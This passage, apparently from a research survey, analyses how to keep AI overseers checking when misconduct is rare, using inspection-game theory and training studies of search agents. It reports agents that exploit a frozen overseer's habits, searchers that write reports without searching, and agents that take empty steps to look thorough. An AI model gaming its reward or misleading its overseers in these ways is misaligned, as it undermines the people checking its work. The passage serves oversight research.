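The equilibrium changes if the inspector can commit to an inspection rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector commits to the random schedule it would use in the ordinary game, the other side acts legally as long as visits remain. In the solver and auditor example, committing to audit slightly more than half of all answers would reduce misconduct from 40% to zero. At a penalty gap of 4, auditing slightly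 more than 12.5% would be enough, so harsher penalties become useful again because they reduce the number of audits needed.

The promise to audit is hard to keep, because once the solver behaves, every audit loses 0.6, and an auditor still in training will learn to skip it. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, analyses a principal in this position. The contract must then give the principal a reason to audit as well as the agent a reason to comply. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) includes a similar case, in which payments make it believable that a principal who hasn't committed to inspecting will still do so with some intermediate probability.

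A principal can also hand the task to somebody with different rewards. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) considers a government that can't commit to a detailed tax audit policy. It shows that the government can do as well as if it could commit, provided it delegates the audits to a manager with a simple incentive scheme based on aggregate results. The AI equivalent is an overseer with its own reward, separate from the principal's running costs. Such arrangements are limited because, as *Commitment versus Flexibility* points out, an enforcement authority may be unable to tie its employees' contracts to the actual level of non-compliance. A developer has the same problem if it sets the catch reward without knowing how much misconduct remains.

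Developers have one advantage over a tax office, because a script can send a fixed random share of runs to the overseer. This determines how often the overseer looks, but not how thoroughly. Holding the overseer accountable for thoroughness is closer to the problem in Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), where the monitor's observations are private and require effort. Agarwal and colleagues describe the solution as occasionally testing the monitor with deliberately arranged violations.

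### Random review of unflagged cases

Agarwal and colleagues propose a different safeguard. A judge, such as a human or a debate between models, reviews every flagged answer and a random share $\rho$ of the unflagged ones. The random sample is drawn after the answer and the auditor's decision whether to flag it are final, and neither the solver nor the auditor sees the draw. If the judge finds misconduct in an unflagged answer, both lose reward. The auditor can therefore no longer hide misconduct by staying silent, and the principal gets labels for some unflagged answers.

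Random review alone can deter the solver, but only with a large penalty. With $\rho$ at 5%, a judge that is always right and an auditor that never flags anything, the solver in the example behaves only if the penalty gap exceeds 10. If the auditor sends proper answers to review more often than bad ones, the judge's false alarms can make good behaviour the riskier choice.

Random review has a limited effect on the auditor. It works like a higher catch reward, so it also weakens as misconduct becomes rare, because there are fewer misses to expose. Suppose the auditor loses 20 for each exposed miss, so that at $\rho = 5\%$ it loses 1 per miss on average. In the simple game, the misconduct rate at which auditing breaks even then falls from 40% to $0.6/2.5 = 24\%$.

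### Slow learners

One objection to this approach is that trained models adapt slowly and may never reach an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues accept this. Models change by small updates, and learning in games with mixed equilibria often cycles, so they judge their method by what the models learned and not by the formula. In other settings, simple learners do get close to the predicted outcome. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study an agent that privately chooses a language model and how many tokens to spend, and receives a share of the result's value. The principal and the agent both learned by trial and error and ended near the theoretical solution. That game involves no inspection, and neither side needs to be unpredictable.

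The objection weakens the exact percentages more than the direction of the pressure. In the example, an audit loses reward on average whenever misconduct is below 40%, whatever state the two models are in. Below that rate, each update tends to reduce auditing, and slow learning only delays the decline. This pressure exists only while the overseer is still learning from the cases it reviews. An overseer with frozen weights keeps its auditing habits when misconduct becomes rare, but an agent in training can learn to exploit them because they don't change.

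### When the reviewed system does not respond

Rarity can reduce checking even if nobody is deterred. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can give a task to an AI system and then decide how much effort $s$ to put into verifying the output. The AI's success rate, $p_a$, is fixed. The worker's gain from verification is

$$(1-p_a)\,B\,\phi(s) - C_v(s),$$

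where $\phi(s)$ is the chance of detecting an error, $B$ the worker's net benefit from redoing a task after detecting one, and $C_v(s)$ the cost of verification. The factor $1-p_a$ is the AI's error rate, so each improvement in the AI makes verification less worthwhile.

Huang and colleagues' illustrative payoffs give $B = 8$ for a worker of medium efficiency. If verification at cost $s$ detects an error with probability $1 - 1/(1+2s)$, and the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker catches 58% of its errors, and 14.8% of all outputs contain an undetected error. At 90% accuracy, the worker catches only 21% of the errors, but the share of outputs with an undetected error falls to 7.9%. Above 93.75% accuracy, the worker stops verifying. Below that level, the share of outputs with an undetected error is proportional to the square root of the AI's error rate, so an AI that makes a quarter as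 many errors leaves half as many undetected.

The institution may want more verification than this, because it can lose more from a failure than the worker does. Huang and colleagues find that a better AI can make some workers less valuable to the institution, because they delegate more and check less. They also find that a small difference in verification ability can change behavior abruptly, so that one worker may delegate every task and verify the output while a slightly less able verifier does every task by hand.

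The AI makes no more errors when this worker stops verifying. But an agent in training against an overseer may behave well only because the overseer is checking, and its misconduct can return when the checks stop. A low rate of misconduct can therefore justify fewer checks in the worker's case, but in the agent's case it can be a result of the checks.

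## Training search agents on final answers

Most training experiments on whether outcome rewards lead to too much or too little investigation use search agents, which are language models that can query a search engine before answering factual questions. Like an overseer, a search agent decides how many checks to make before it commits to an answer, and developers usually reward only that answer.

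The standard training method comes from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions about facts in Wikipedia. The model reasons, writes a query, reads the three passages that come back, and repeats this until it answers or reaches a limit. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, with nothing added or subtracted for searching.

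Averaged over seven sets of questions, Jin and colleagues' best model got 43.1% right. A model with one fixed retrieval per question got 30.4%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning without search got 27.6%. In the run where they counted searches, the model searched more as training went on, so an outcome reward can teach a model to investigate. They trained the best model with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate expected reward. With GRPO, the models learned faster, but the reward collapsed after many steps.

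### How GRPO changes the number of searches

GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same question, so a question changes how much the model searches only if attempts with more searches get different rewards from attempts with fewer. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and searches in four of them. Three of the four attempts with a search are right, but only one of the four without. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the attempts with a search and −2 for the others, so training makes searching more likely.

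On an easy question, all eight attempts may be right, some with no searches and some with four. Every advantage is then zero, so the outcome reward gives no signal about effort and doesn't reduce unnecessary searching. Training on hard questions increases searching, and because the same network answers both, it is likely to search more on questions that don't need it.

Even a tiny penalty on each search reverses this, as the earlier example with one and three checks showed. The strength of the push depends on how far an attempt is from the group's average number of searches. Suppose the eight right attempts use 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 searches, and each search reduces the reward by $\rho$. The mean reward is $1 - 2\rho$ and the standard deviation is about $1.22\rho$, so an attempt with $n_i$ searches gets

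$$A_i = \frac{(1-\rho n_i) - (1-2\rho)}{1.22\,\rho} = -\frac{n_i - 2}{1.22}.$$

The size of the penalty cancels out, so the attempt without a search gets +1.63 and the attempt with four gets −1.63, whether $\rho$ is 0.1 or 0.0001. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Should a VLM Look?* for any group of correct attempts that differ only in how many penalized calls they make. If two of the eight attempts were wrong, the standard deviation would be about 0.43, and at $\rho = 0.01$ an extra search would lower the advantage by only 0.023. When all eight are correct, an extra search lowers it by 0.82, about 35 times as much.

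The push against each search is strongest when searching has become rare. If seven right attempts make no search and the eighth makes one, the eighth gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{7}$, or −2.65. *TAP* (2026) derives that a single penalized attempt in a group of $G$ gets $-\sqrt{G-1}$, however large the penalty. Groups with a few wrong answers can have a milder form of the problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers groups with 15 right answers out of 16, where a length penalty can give right answers a negative advantage just for being longer than average.

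Several variants of GRPO avoid this. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small penalty stays small. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This solves the problem only if the filter uses correctness alone, because the penalty makes the total rewards in such a group unequal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the main difference between the three methods to how they handle the standard deviation.

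Leaving out the division does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model learned to solve school mathematics problems. It reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs with Dr. GRPO and 52.6% in a standard run, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. However, these problems involve no tools.

Peng and colleagues keep the division for the answer reward but not for the penalty. They also never divide by less than 0.15. Their model answers questions about images and can zoom in on details. With this method, the model zoomed in 1.78 times per question on one benchmark and averaged 76.1% accuracy over seven. When they normalized the reward as a whole, it zoomed in only 0.78 times and averaged 64.5%, slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. That version also lacked the minimum of 0.15, so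 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalizing the penalty.

### When agents search too much

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked an agent trained only on an outcome reward. By step 50, the agent searched in almost every attempt, even when it could have answered from memory. The share of its searches that came after it already had enough evidence kept rising, approaching half. This fits the GRPO arithmetic for an agent that often benefits from searching and loses nothing by searching again.

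Tang and colleagues then tried a fixed penalty on searches. Accuracy was lower than with the outcome reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250 as the number of searches dropped sharply. They conclude that a uniform penalty also suppresses searches that the model needs. GRPO's normalization may have contributed, but they didn't test that. They also found that the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so no fixed limit on searches suits the whole run.

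The SAAS method tests how much searching the current model needs for each question. The model attempts the question several times with search switched off and several times with it on. If at least two attempts without search are right, SAAS penalizes every search on that question. If no attempt without search is right but some with search are, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest used in any right attempt. On the remaining questions, it doesn't penalize searches. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only after a first stage in which the model learns from answer quality alone.

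The next table compares SAAS with Search-R1 and with HiPRAG, a method that rewards individual search steps. The figures are averages over seven sets of questions, and the search counts are per question.

| Method | Accuracy, 3B model | Searches, 3B model | Accuracy, 7B model | Searches, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
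| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

SAAS is the most accurate method on the smaller model. On the larger model, it scores 1.1 points below HiPRAG but uses fewer than half as many searches. With SAAS, 6.3% of the larger model's searches were wasted because they came after it already had enough evidence, compared with 18.9% under Search-R1.

Without the first stage, the smaller model made 0.95 searches per question, and its accuracy fell to 40.9%. SAAS adds its penalty before GRPO normalizes the rewards, so the size of the penalty still cancels out when all answers in a group are fully correct. SAAS protects useful searches through its rule about which searches to penalize.

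### When agents stop searching

*MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for a team of agents. A Leader splits the question into subtasks, Searchers look for evidence and write reports, and an Answerer writes the answer from the reports that the Leader selects. One 4-billion-parameter model plays every role, with a different prompt for each. In one version, the Searchers learned only from whether the team's final answer was right. Sun and colleagues tested that version on the same 1,000 questions every 100 steps.

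| Training step | Runs without any search | Runs that ended with an answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

In a final test of 20,000 runs, the team never searched, but 99.5% of the runs still contained subtasks and written reports. A supervisor who read only the reports could have believed that the Searchers had done their work. The team averaged 17.8% accuracy on seven sets of questions, down from 28.6% before any training.

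The Searchers got credit only indirectly. All Searchers in a run received the same advantage, whether or not the Leader passed on their reports, and a Searcher got no credit for a good report if the Answerer misused it. When all five attempts at a question had the same outcome, the Searchers' advantage was zero. Because the roles share one model, an update for one role also changes the others. For example, training the Answerer to answer more readily from memory might also make the Searchers write reports from memory.

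A small bonus for search activity did not prevent the collapse. The Leader could earn up to a tenth of its maximum reward when the Searchers searched. But when no attempt in a group contains a search, the bonus is zero for all of them, so GRPO cannot reinforce searching.

The table suggests that the 12-step limit also contributed to the collapse. At step 300, half of the runs ended without an answer and so scored zero. About 52% of the answers the team did give were right, compared with 22% at step 400. The questions it finished were probably easier, but the gap suggests that searching improved the answers while often keeping the team from finishing in time. Training also let the Answerer submit five candidates and counted the run as right if any matched, so guessing was more rewarding than the single-answer test results suggest. Sun and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

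In a simpler team, one Searcher reported directly to the Answerer. Its reward was 90% correctness and 10% a bonus for searching, and after training it made 2.86 searches per question and got 36.1% right. Sun and colleagues used this trained model as a teacher for the larger team. The larger team's Searchers learned, word by word, to favor what the teacher was more likely to write, even when the team's final answer was wrong. The larger team then made 5.39 searches per question and got 38.7% right. More direct feedback therefore kept the Searchers searching in both teams, although the simpler team also had a search bonus.

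### Hidden limits and the number of searches

Agents can also learn to search less when searching isn't penalized. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on questions that need two to four linked facts. They compared three rewards: exact match, partial credit for overlapping words, and partial credit with a minimum of 0.1 for a well-formed answer. In the longest runs, tool calls per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4 with partial credit and from 6.5 to 4.3 with the added minimum. With exact match, they ended at 6.2, close to where they began.

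Jayadas and colleagues suspect that a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt acted as a hidden penalty on length. At the start of training, 62 to 68% of attempts reached the limit, and these almost never contained a valid answer. Shorter attempts therefore received more reward, especially when partly right answers received partial reward. Alternatively, the model may already have tended to search briefly before this training, and the study has no control that would rule this out.

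Among attempts that ended with an answer, accuracy was highest at two searches under all three rewards. With exact match, for example, 38.6% of such attempts were right. Jayadas and colleagues warn against concluding that a third search does harm:

- Attempts with the most searches often run into a limit, and an attempt without an answer scores zero whatever it found.
- Harder questions need more searches, which could explain the milder decline between two and four.
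- The share of attempts that end with an answer differs between rewards, from 77% with exact match to 95% with the added minimum, so the curves cover different selections of attempts.

In seven of the nine runs, saved versions of the model that made more tool calls were also more accurate. A plot of an overseer's accuracy against its number of checks would be just as hard to interpret, because difficult cases usually need more checks.

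In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) found a similar effect of limited space in a larger agent that researches questions on the live web. When they halved the amount of text the agent could keep in view, from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens, the agent made far fewer tool calls as training went on. A third of its test attempts ended without a valid answer, compared with about one in 800 at the larger size. Accuracy fell by more than half on all three benchmarks, though a chart of tool calls alone could make the change look like a gain in efficiency.

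### Paying for search

Nong and colleagues also reward tool calls directly, but only if the answer earns some credit. Each call adds 0.5% to the answer's reward, up to 15% at 30 calls. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 51.1% to 59.8% when they combined this bonus with more room for text and a method for removing old search results. They never trained an agent without the bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

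Their algorithm divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, as GRPO does. If all the answers in a group are fully correct, a small bonus therefore pushes the agent towards more calls as strongly as a large one would, just as a small penalty would push it towards fewer. The bonus stops having this effect only when every attempt reaches 30 calls. The trained agent averaged 55 calls in testing.

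A developer can instead reward an agent for what its searches find. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *BEYOND OUTCOME REWARD*, first examined agents trained with exact match as the only reward. In 23.4% of its attempts, the 3-billion-parameter agent either did not search at all, repeated a query or wrote an invalid one. The same agent can therefore search too little on some questions and waste searches on others, which the average number of searches would not show.

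The method trains searching and answering separately. In the first stage, the reward is 1 if any retrieved passage contains the reference answer, regardless of the agent's answer. In the second, the reward depends on whether the agent's answer exactly matches the reference. The share of attempts with a search defect fell to 14.6% after the first stage and 7.0% after the second. Accuracy across seven question sets was 36.3%, compared with 33.6% for Search-R1 and 35.0% for an agent trained on both rewards at once. The first stage must be short because, after about 50 steps, the agent's answers suddenly got worse even though it kept getting better at finding evidence.

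Neither reward tests whether the agent needed a search or used the result. Peng and colleagues test both by measuring, for each zoom, how much probability the model gives to the right answer when it answers immediately, when it sees the real detail, and when random patches of the image replace that detail. A zoom earns a bonus if the final answer is right and the probability with the real detail exceeds the other two by a set margin. Every other zoom lowers the reward by 0.05.

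Before reinforcement learning, their model zoomed in 2.68 times per question on one benchmark, and 88% of the zooms failed at least one of the two comparisons. An outcome reward cut the number to 1.84, but 82% still failed. With the new reward, the model zoomed about as often (1.78 times), but only 31% of the zooms failed, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 89.5%. The outcome reward mostly made the model zoom less often and did little to make the zooms more useful. Extending the method to an overseer would be difficult, because nobody has defined the equivalent of random patches for a log file or a test run.

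### Why question answering may mislead about oversight

Agents tend to search too much when guesses usually fail, searches often supply the answer, and extra searches carry no penalty. They tend to search too little when guesses do nearly as well, when a penalty or a tight limit makes searching risky, or when the searching step gets little credit for a right answer.

Question answering usually meets the conditions for too much search. Without searching, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model in *Search-R1* got 18% of questions right, and training with search raised this to 43%. Investigation can improve accuracy much less in routine oversight. In the running case, an overseer that clears every review without reading it is right 95% of the time, so even perfect investigation could add only five percentage points.

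This difference can reverse the direction of training. Suppose seven of eight attempts clear a review without reading it, while the eighth runs a check that always reveals the truth and then gives the right verdict. Without a penalty, every attempt at a clean review has an advantage of zero because all eight verdicts are right. In a review with misconduct, only the eighth attempt is right, and its advantage is +2.65. Training therefore makes checking more common, as it did in *Search-R1*.

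If the check reduces the reward by 0.01, the eighth attempt's advantage is −2.65 in a clean review and still +2.65 in a review with misconduct. Clean reviews are 19 times as common, so the average is about −2.4, and training eliminates the check even though it is perfectly accurate and the penalty is small. The average would reach zero only if half of the reviews contained misconduct. Without the division by the standard deviation, the eighth attempt's average advantage is +0.035. It stays positive for any penalty below 0.05, which is how much perfect information raises the average reward at this base rate.

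The remedies from question answering also need changes before they suit an overseer. SAAS treats a right answer without search as a sign that the model already knows the answer. If an overseer clears by default, a right answer without search would show only that the review was clean. SAAS would then penalize every check in the 95% of reviews that are clean, even though the overseer can't tell which ones are clean until it has checked.

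A bonus for checks that accompany a right verdict would instead teach an overseer to make useless checks. If 95% of reviews are clean, it could make 30 irrelevant checks, clear every review and collect the full bonus 95% of the time. A reward for checks that improve the verdict would do little to encourage checking in routine work, because finding no problem raises the probability that a review is clean only from 95% to 98.8%.

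Rewarding the discovery of evidence is even harder in clean reviews. In question answering, a single passage can contain the answer, and a program can find it by matching words, but no single file in a clean workspace shows that the agent did nothing wrong. To reward a thorough search that finds nothing, the principal would need someone to list the places where each kind of misconduct could have left traces.

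## Simulations where the sufficient evidence is known

A developer who trains a question-answering agent knows the right answer, but not how much evidence the agent needed before giving it. In a simulated world with known rules, a program can compute that too. The rules determine what each action would reveal in every possible state of the world, so the program can calculate the exact posterior after each step and distinguish a supported answer from a lucky guess. Sin and colleagues built a process reward from this posterior and call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs.

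### One early guess, three scores

In their four-cups example, the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, and the red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Before each action, the agent writes a line listing the answers it still thinks are possible. The table shows how three rewards score the agent's next turn if the cylinder is under cup 4. The judge is a model that can see the cylinder and scores the agent's line by the share of its claims that are true.

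| Agent's line and action | Outcome reward | Judge that knows the answer | Posterior reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cups 2, 4", lifts cup 2 | decided later | 1/2 | 0.00 |
| "Cups 2, 4", answers cup 4 | 1 | 1/2 | −7.42 |
| "Cup 4", answers cup 4 | 1 | 1 | −7.42 |

If the cylinder were under cup 2, both answers would get an outcome reward of 0 and the judge would give the last line a 0, but the posterior rewards would stay the same.

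Over many episodes, the outcome reward also favours the lift, which leads to a reward of nearly 1, while a guess averages 1/2. The main benefit of the posterior is that the learner doesn't have to discover this from noisy results. Under the judge's scores, however, the unsupported line "cup 4" averages 1/2, the same as the accurate line, so even unlimited training would give the agent no reason to prefer the accurate one.

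### The teacher's stopping rule

The posterior reward compares the agent with a teacher, which is a program that acts on the exact posterior. If $b(y)$ is the posterior probability that answer $y$ is right, the teacher values giving that answer at step $t$ as

$$Q(y) = \log\big(\delta(t)\,\hat\varphi\,b(y)\big).$$

Here $\delta(t)$ is a time discount, and $\hat\varphi$ measures how reliably the agent picks the most probable answer. When the agent often misreads its evidence, $\hat\varphi$ is low and the teacher requires more evidence before an answer. The value of a check is the value of the best action after its result, averaged over the possible results, so it includes the value of later checks, up to a limited depth.

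Let $\Delta$ be the value of the best answer minus the value of the best check. The teacher answers with probability

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.1,$$

and the reward for an action is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of taking it.

In the cups task, each step multiplies the discount by 0.98. For an agent that reads its evidence correctly, answering now has a value of $\log 0.5 = -0.693$. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 lets the agent answer with certainty one step later, which has a value of $\log 0.98 = -0.020$. So $\Delta = -0.673$, and the teacher answers now with a probability of only about 0.0012. Each cup gets half of that probability, which gives the table's value of $\log 0.0006 = -7.42$.

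During training, the model writes 32 alternative turns at each point it reaches, and each turn becomes more likely if its reward is higher than the average of the others. The method compares actions taken on the same evidence, whereas GRPO compares whole episodes. Sin and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### What training changed

Three small models that read images as well as text trained on tasks from HiddenGames, a set of seven puzzles that includes the cups task and Minesweeper. Two other benchmarks were used only for testing. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture up to 35 times and picks an answer from a list of eight or ten. In RoboQuest, a robot searches for, inspects and tests objects in simulated kitchens, for example by weighing parcels to find the odd one out.

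Evidence counts as sufficient when one answer has a posterior probability of at least 95%. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so its evidence counts as sufficient once the agent's observations meet every requirement on a list. The next table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
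| PPO, outcome reward | 24.4% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO, outcome reward and judge | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| Posterior reward | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

With the posterior reward, the share of episodes in which the agent answered on sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on HiddenGames, from 0.4% to 12% on Pro-Worlds, and from 36% to 74% on RoboQuest. After GRPO with an outcome reward, the agents still answered too early in about 82% of episodes, compared with 80% before training and 41% under the posterior reward.

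The agents also began to act on their stated beliefs. When the evidence was insufficient and they still listed several possibilities, they answered on 0.1 to 2.2% of turns, down from 3 to 68%.

The outcome reward failed, but a longer run, or one that started from easier puzzles, might have taught more. The GRPO runs lasted at most 50 updates of 32 episodes each, while the posterior method scored tens of thousands of single turns. At the end of the GRPO runs, 19 to 53% of the groups still contained no successful episode and so gave no signal. The GRPO agents also wrote no belief line, and adding one raises accuracy by about 4 points even without training. The experiment is good evidence that a posterior reward teaches stopping faster than an outcome reward does, but it doesn't establish how well agents would learn to stop after a long run on the outcome reward.

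### Better stopping, but no better checks

An agent can become more accurate by answering at higher levels of evidence or by answering better at the same level. Let $f(e)$ be the share of episodes in which an agent answers at evidence level $e$, and $a(e)$ its accuracy there. The gain from training then splits exactly into

$$\sum_e \big(f_{\text{new}}(e)-f_{\text{old}}(e)\big)\,\bar a(e) \;+\; \sum_e \big(a_{\text{new}}(e)-a_{\text{old}}(e)\big)\,\bar f(e),$$

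where bars denote the average of the two agents. On HiddenGames, more evidence contributed +26.7 percentage points and accuracy at the same evidence −8.5. The two parts were +15.8 and −2.8 on Pro-Worlds, and +31.8 and +0.3 on RoboQuest. The whole improvement therefore came from stopping later.

The trained agents made more checks but chose them about as well as the untrained agents did. They picked one of the teacher's best actions in 40% of HiddenGames states, compared with 37% for the untrained agents. On Pro-Worlds, the figures were 53% and 52%. Each of the teacher's actions on Pro-Worlds raises the posterior probability of the right answer by 5.9 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.3 for any agent, trained or untrained.

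This matters little when every check is about equally useful, but a great deal when evidence is hard to find. On a task where the agent presses buttons to find out which lamp each one controls, accuracy rose by 51 points. In a maze task where the agent must work out which room holds a key, training with the posterior reward brought almost no gain. The teacher always succeeds there in about eight steps, but 64 random steps settle the answer in only 18% of games. Looking for one undone edit in a long history is more like the maze task than the lamp task, so patience alone may not help an overseer much.

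The reward explains why the choice of checks didn't improve. An early answer can lower the reward by more than 7, while a check that reveals nothing lowers it by only 0.2 in most tasks, so one of the models learned to postpone its answer with empty steps, such as turning on the spot in the maze. When Sin and colleagues retrained it with a larger penalty for such steps, the share of steps that added evidence rose from 21% to 28% on the training puzzles but hardly changed on the other two benchmarks. A process reward that only punishes early verdicts can therefore produce behavior much like searching just to appear thorough.

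Rewarding accurate statements of belief didn't help either. An ablation on one model added a reward for listing exactly the answers that the evidence still allowed. On HiddenGames, the share of turns with an exact list rose from 39% to 57%, but accuracy stayed at about 36%. On RoboQuest, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 45.8%. The agent had learned to answer whenever it listed a single possibility. On HiddenGames turns where it had narrowed the list to one answer too early, it answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the extra reward. With the belief reward alone, the model did no better than an untrained one.

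With more patience, the agents also gave more wrong answers on sufficient evidence. These rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%, because the agents reached decisive evidence more often and then misread it. An overseer that made this mistake would appear to have investigated carefully and reached the wrong verdict by bad luck.

### When a tool keeps failing

Agents can also ignore their own judgment in the other direction and keep searching when it is useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this by deliberately breaking a search tool. Their agents had eight actions to answer a question that needed two linked facts. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. In some runs it failed throughout, while in others it recovered after one to three results or worked at first and failed later, so always giving up at once or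 always persisting was a poor policy.

After each result, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful. The agent never saw this exchange. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. After five judgments of "useless" in a row, five of the seven agents still answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When it was forced to answer from memory at that point, it got 114 right.

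To find out what makes agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step. They measured how likely an agent was to answer after an unbroken run of useless results, then subtracted how likely it was to answer when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up scores above zero, and one that stops based only on the number of steps taken scores zero. The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02.

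Prompts changed when the agents stopped but rarely tied stopping to the evidence:

- Told that it could answer from memory, Qwen3-8B gave up too soon. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.
- Told its budget, each of the three smaller models gave most of its answers on the last permitted action. When the budget doubled to sixteen actions, they moved their answers to the sixteenth and were no more accurate.
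- Told that each call cost 0.05 of the reward for a right answer, the smaller models still waited for the deadline.
- Shown a running count of their own useless judgments, they still did not stop because of it.

The reliable remedy was to take the decision to stop away from the agent. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the program running it removed every option except answering. Average success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly followed the evidence when deciding for itself when to stop, and its average gain of 2 points was not statistically significant.

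Search-R1, the outcome-trained search agent from the previous section, also failed to adjust. With a broken tool, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used up its budget on 45%. At a given step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures. But it called 89% of real results useless, so it may have failed partly because it judges evidence poorly.

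Making an agent continue seems harder than making it stop. Sin and colleagues had the program reject each agent's first answer and ask whether the evidence was enough. On the cups, lamps and similar tasks, the untrained agents went back to checking in only 2 to 17% of cases and otherwise repeated their answer. The same question raised accuracy on RoboQuest by 6 to 11 points, but the program could not read the evidence, so it could not signal when the agent should continue.

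A forced answer is also less attractive in oversight than in a quiz. If an overseer's log search keeps returning nothing useful, a forced verdict would usually be "clear", which would benefit an agent that had damaged the logs. Switching to another source or passing the case to a human would be safer. Zhang and colleagues offered models a slower backup search that worked. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched early, but by the fourth action Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions.

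The limit of five also suits only the failures in the experiment. In an extra test where the tool recovered after five useless results, the rule stopped the tool calls just before the recovery and cut Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points.

### When each inspection has a price

The remaining simulations put an explicit price on looking. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, generate environments from mathematical problems that they have already solved, so they can score any sequence of actions against a known optimum. In one family, based on a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, the agent can inspect options of unknown value, each at its own price, and then claim one. Weitzman's solution gives each unopened option $i$ a threshold $z_i$ at which inspection just breaks even:

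$$c_i = \mathbb{E}[\max(v_i - z_i,\,0)],$$

where $c_i$ is the price of inspection and $v_i$ the unknown value. The agent should open the option with the highest threshold first and stop when the best value found exceeds every remaining threshold. Unlike the overseer in Wald's problem, it gains by finding something better, not by becoming surer of a single fact.

Shen and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on inventory, delivery and bargaining tasks, then tested it on costly inspection, which it had never practised. The reward depended only on the final result, net of all costs. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small cost kept its small weight.

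One pair of test runs shows the hoped-for improvement. Both the untrained and the trained agent found the same best option, worth 93.29, early on. The untrained agent then inspected all 14 options at a total cost of 134 and ended with a loss of 40.71. The trained agent stopped after eight inspections costing 27 and ended with a gain of 66.29. It reasoned that more inspections would reduce its net value unless it found something dramatically better, which is close to Weitzman's rule.

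Shen and colleagues present this pair as an illustration, and the average results are much weaker. On a scale where 0 means no better than inspecting everything and 1 means the best choice in hindsight, the score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376, in one training run tested on 100 environments. No agent could reach 1 without hindsight. On a related task, where the agent sees options one by one and can't return to one it has passed, the score rose from 0.350 to 0.767. So the training clearly improved the timing of decisions, but there is little evidence that it taught agents to weigh the penalty for each inspection.

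Training also corrected the opposite mistake, checking too little. In a task about stocking a shelf under a shared budget, the untrained agent wrote that it needed to inspect the items, but it looked at only four of eight before it began to commit its budget. The trained agent looked at all eight first and found the best plan. An outcome reward that includes costs can therefore lead to more checking in one task and less in another, as appropriate. But these agents practised on tasks where good decisions were often rewarded, and in routine review they are not.

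### From puzzles to real reviews

Basing the reward on a posterior removes luck from it, but doesn't make checking worthwhile when misconduct is rare. In the running case, a verdict of "clear" has a 95% chance of being right before the overseer opens a file, so it already meets Sin and colleagues' standard for sufficient evidence. Their puzzles start with much more uncertainty, since the best first guess is right 13% of the time on Pro-Worlds and 19% on the tabletop tasks.

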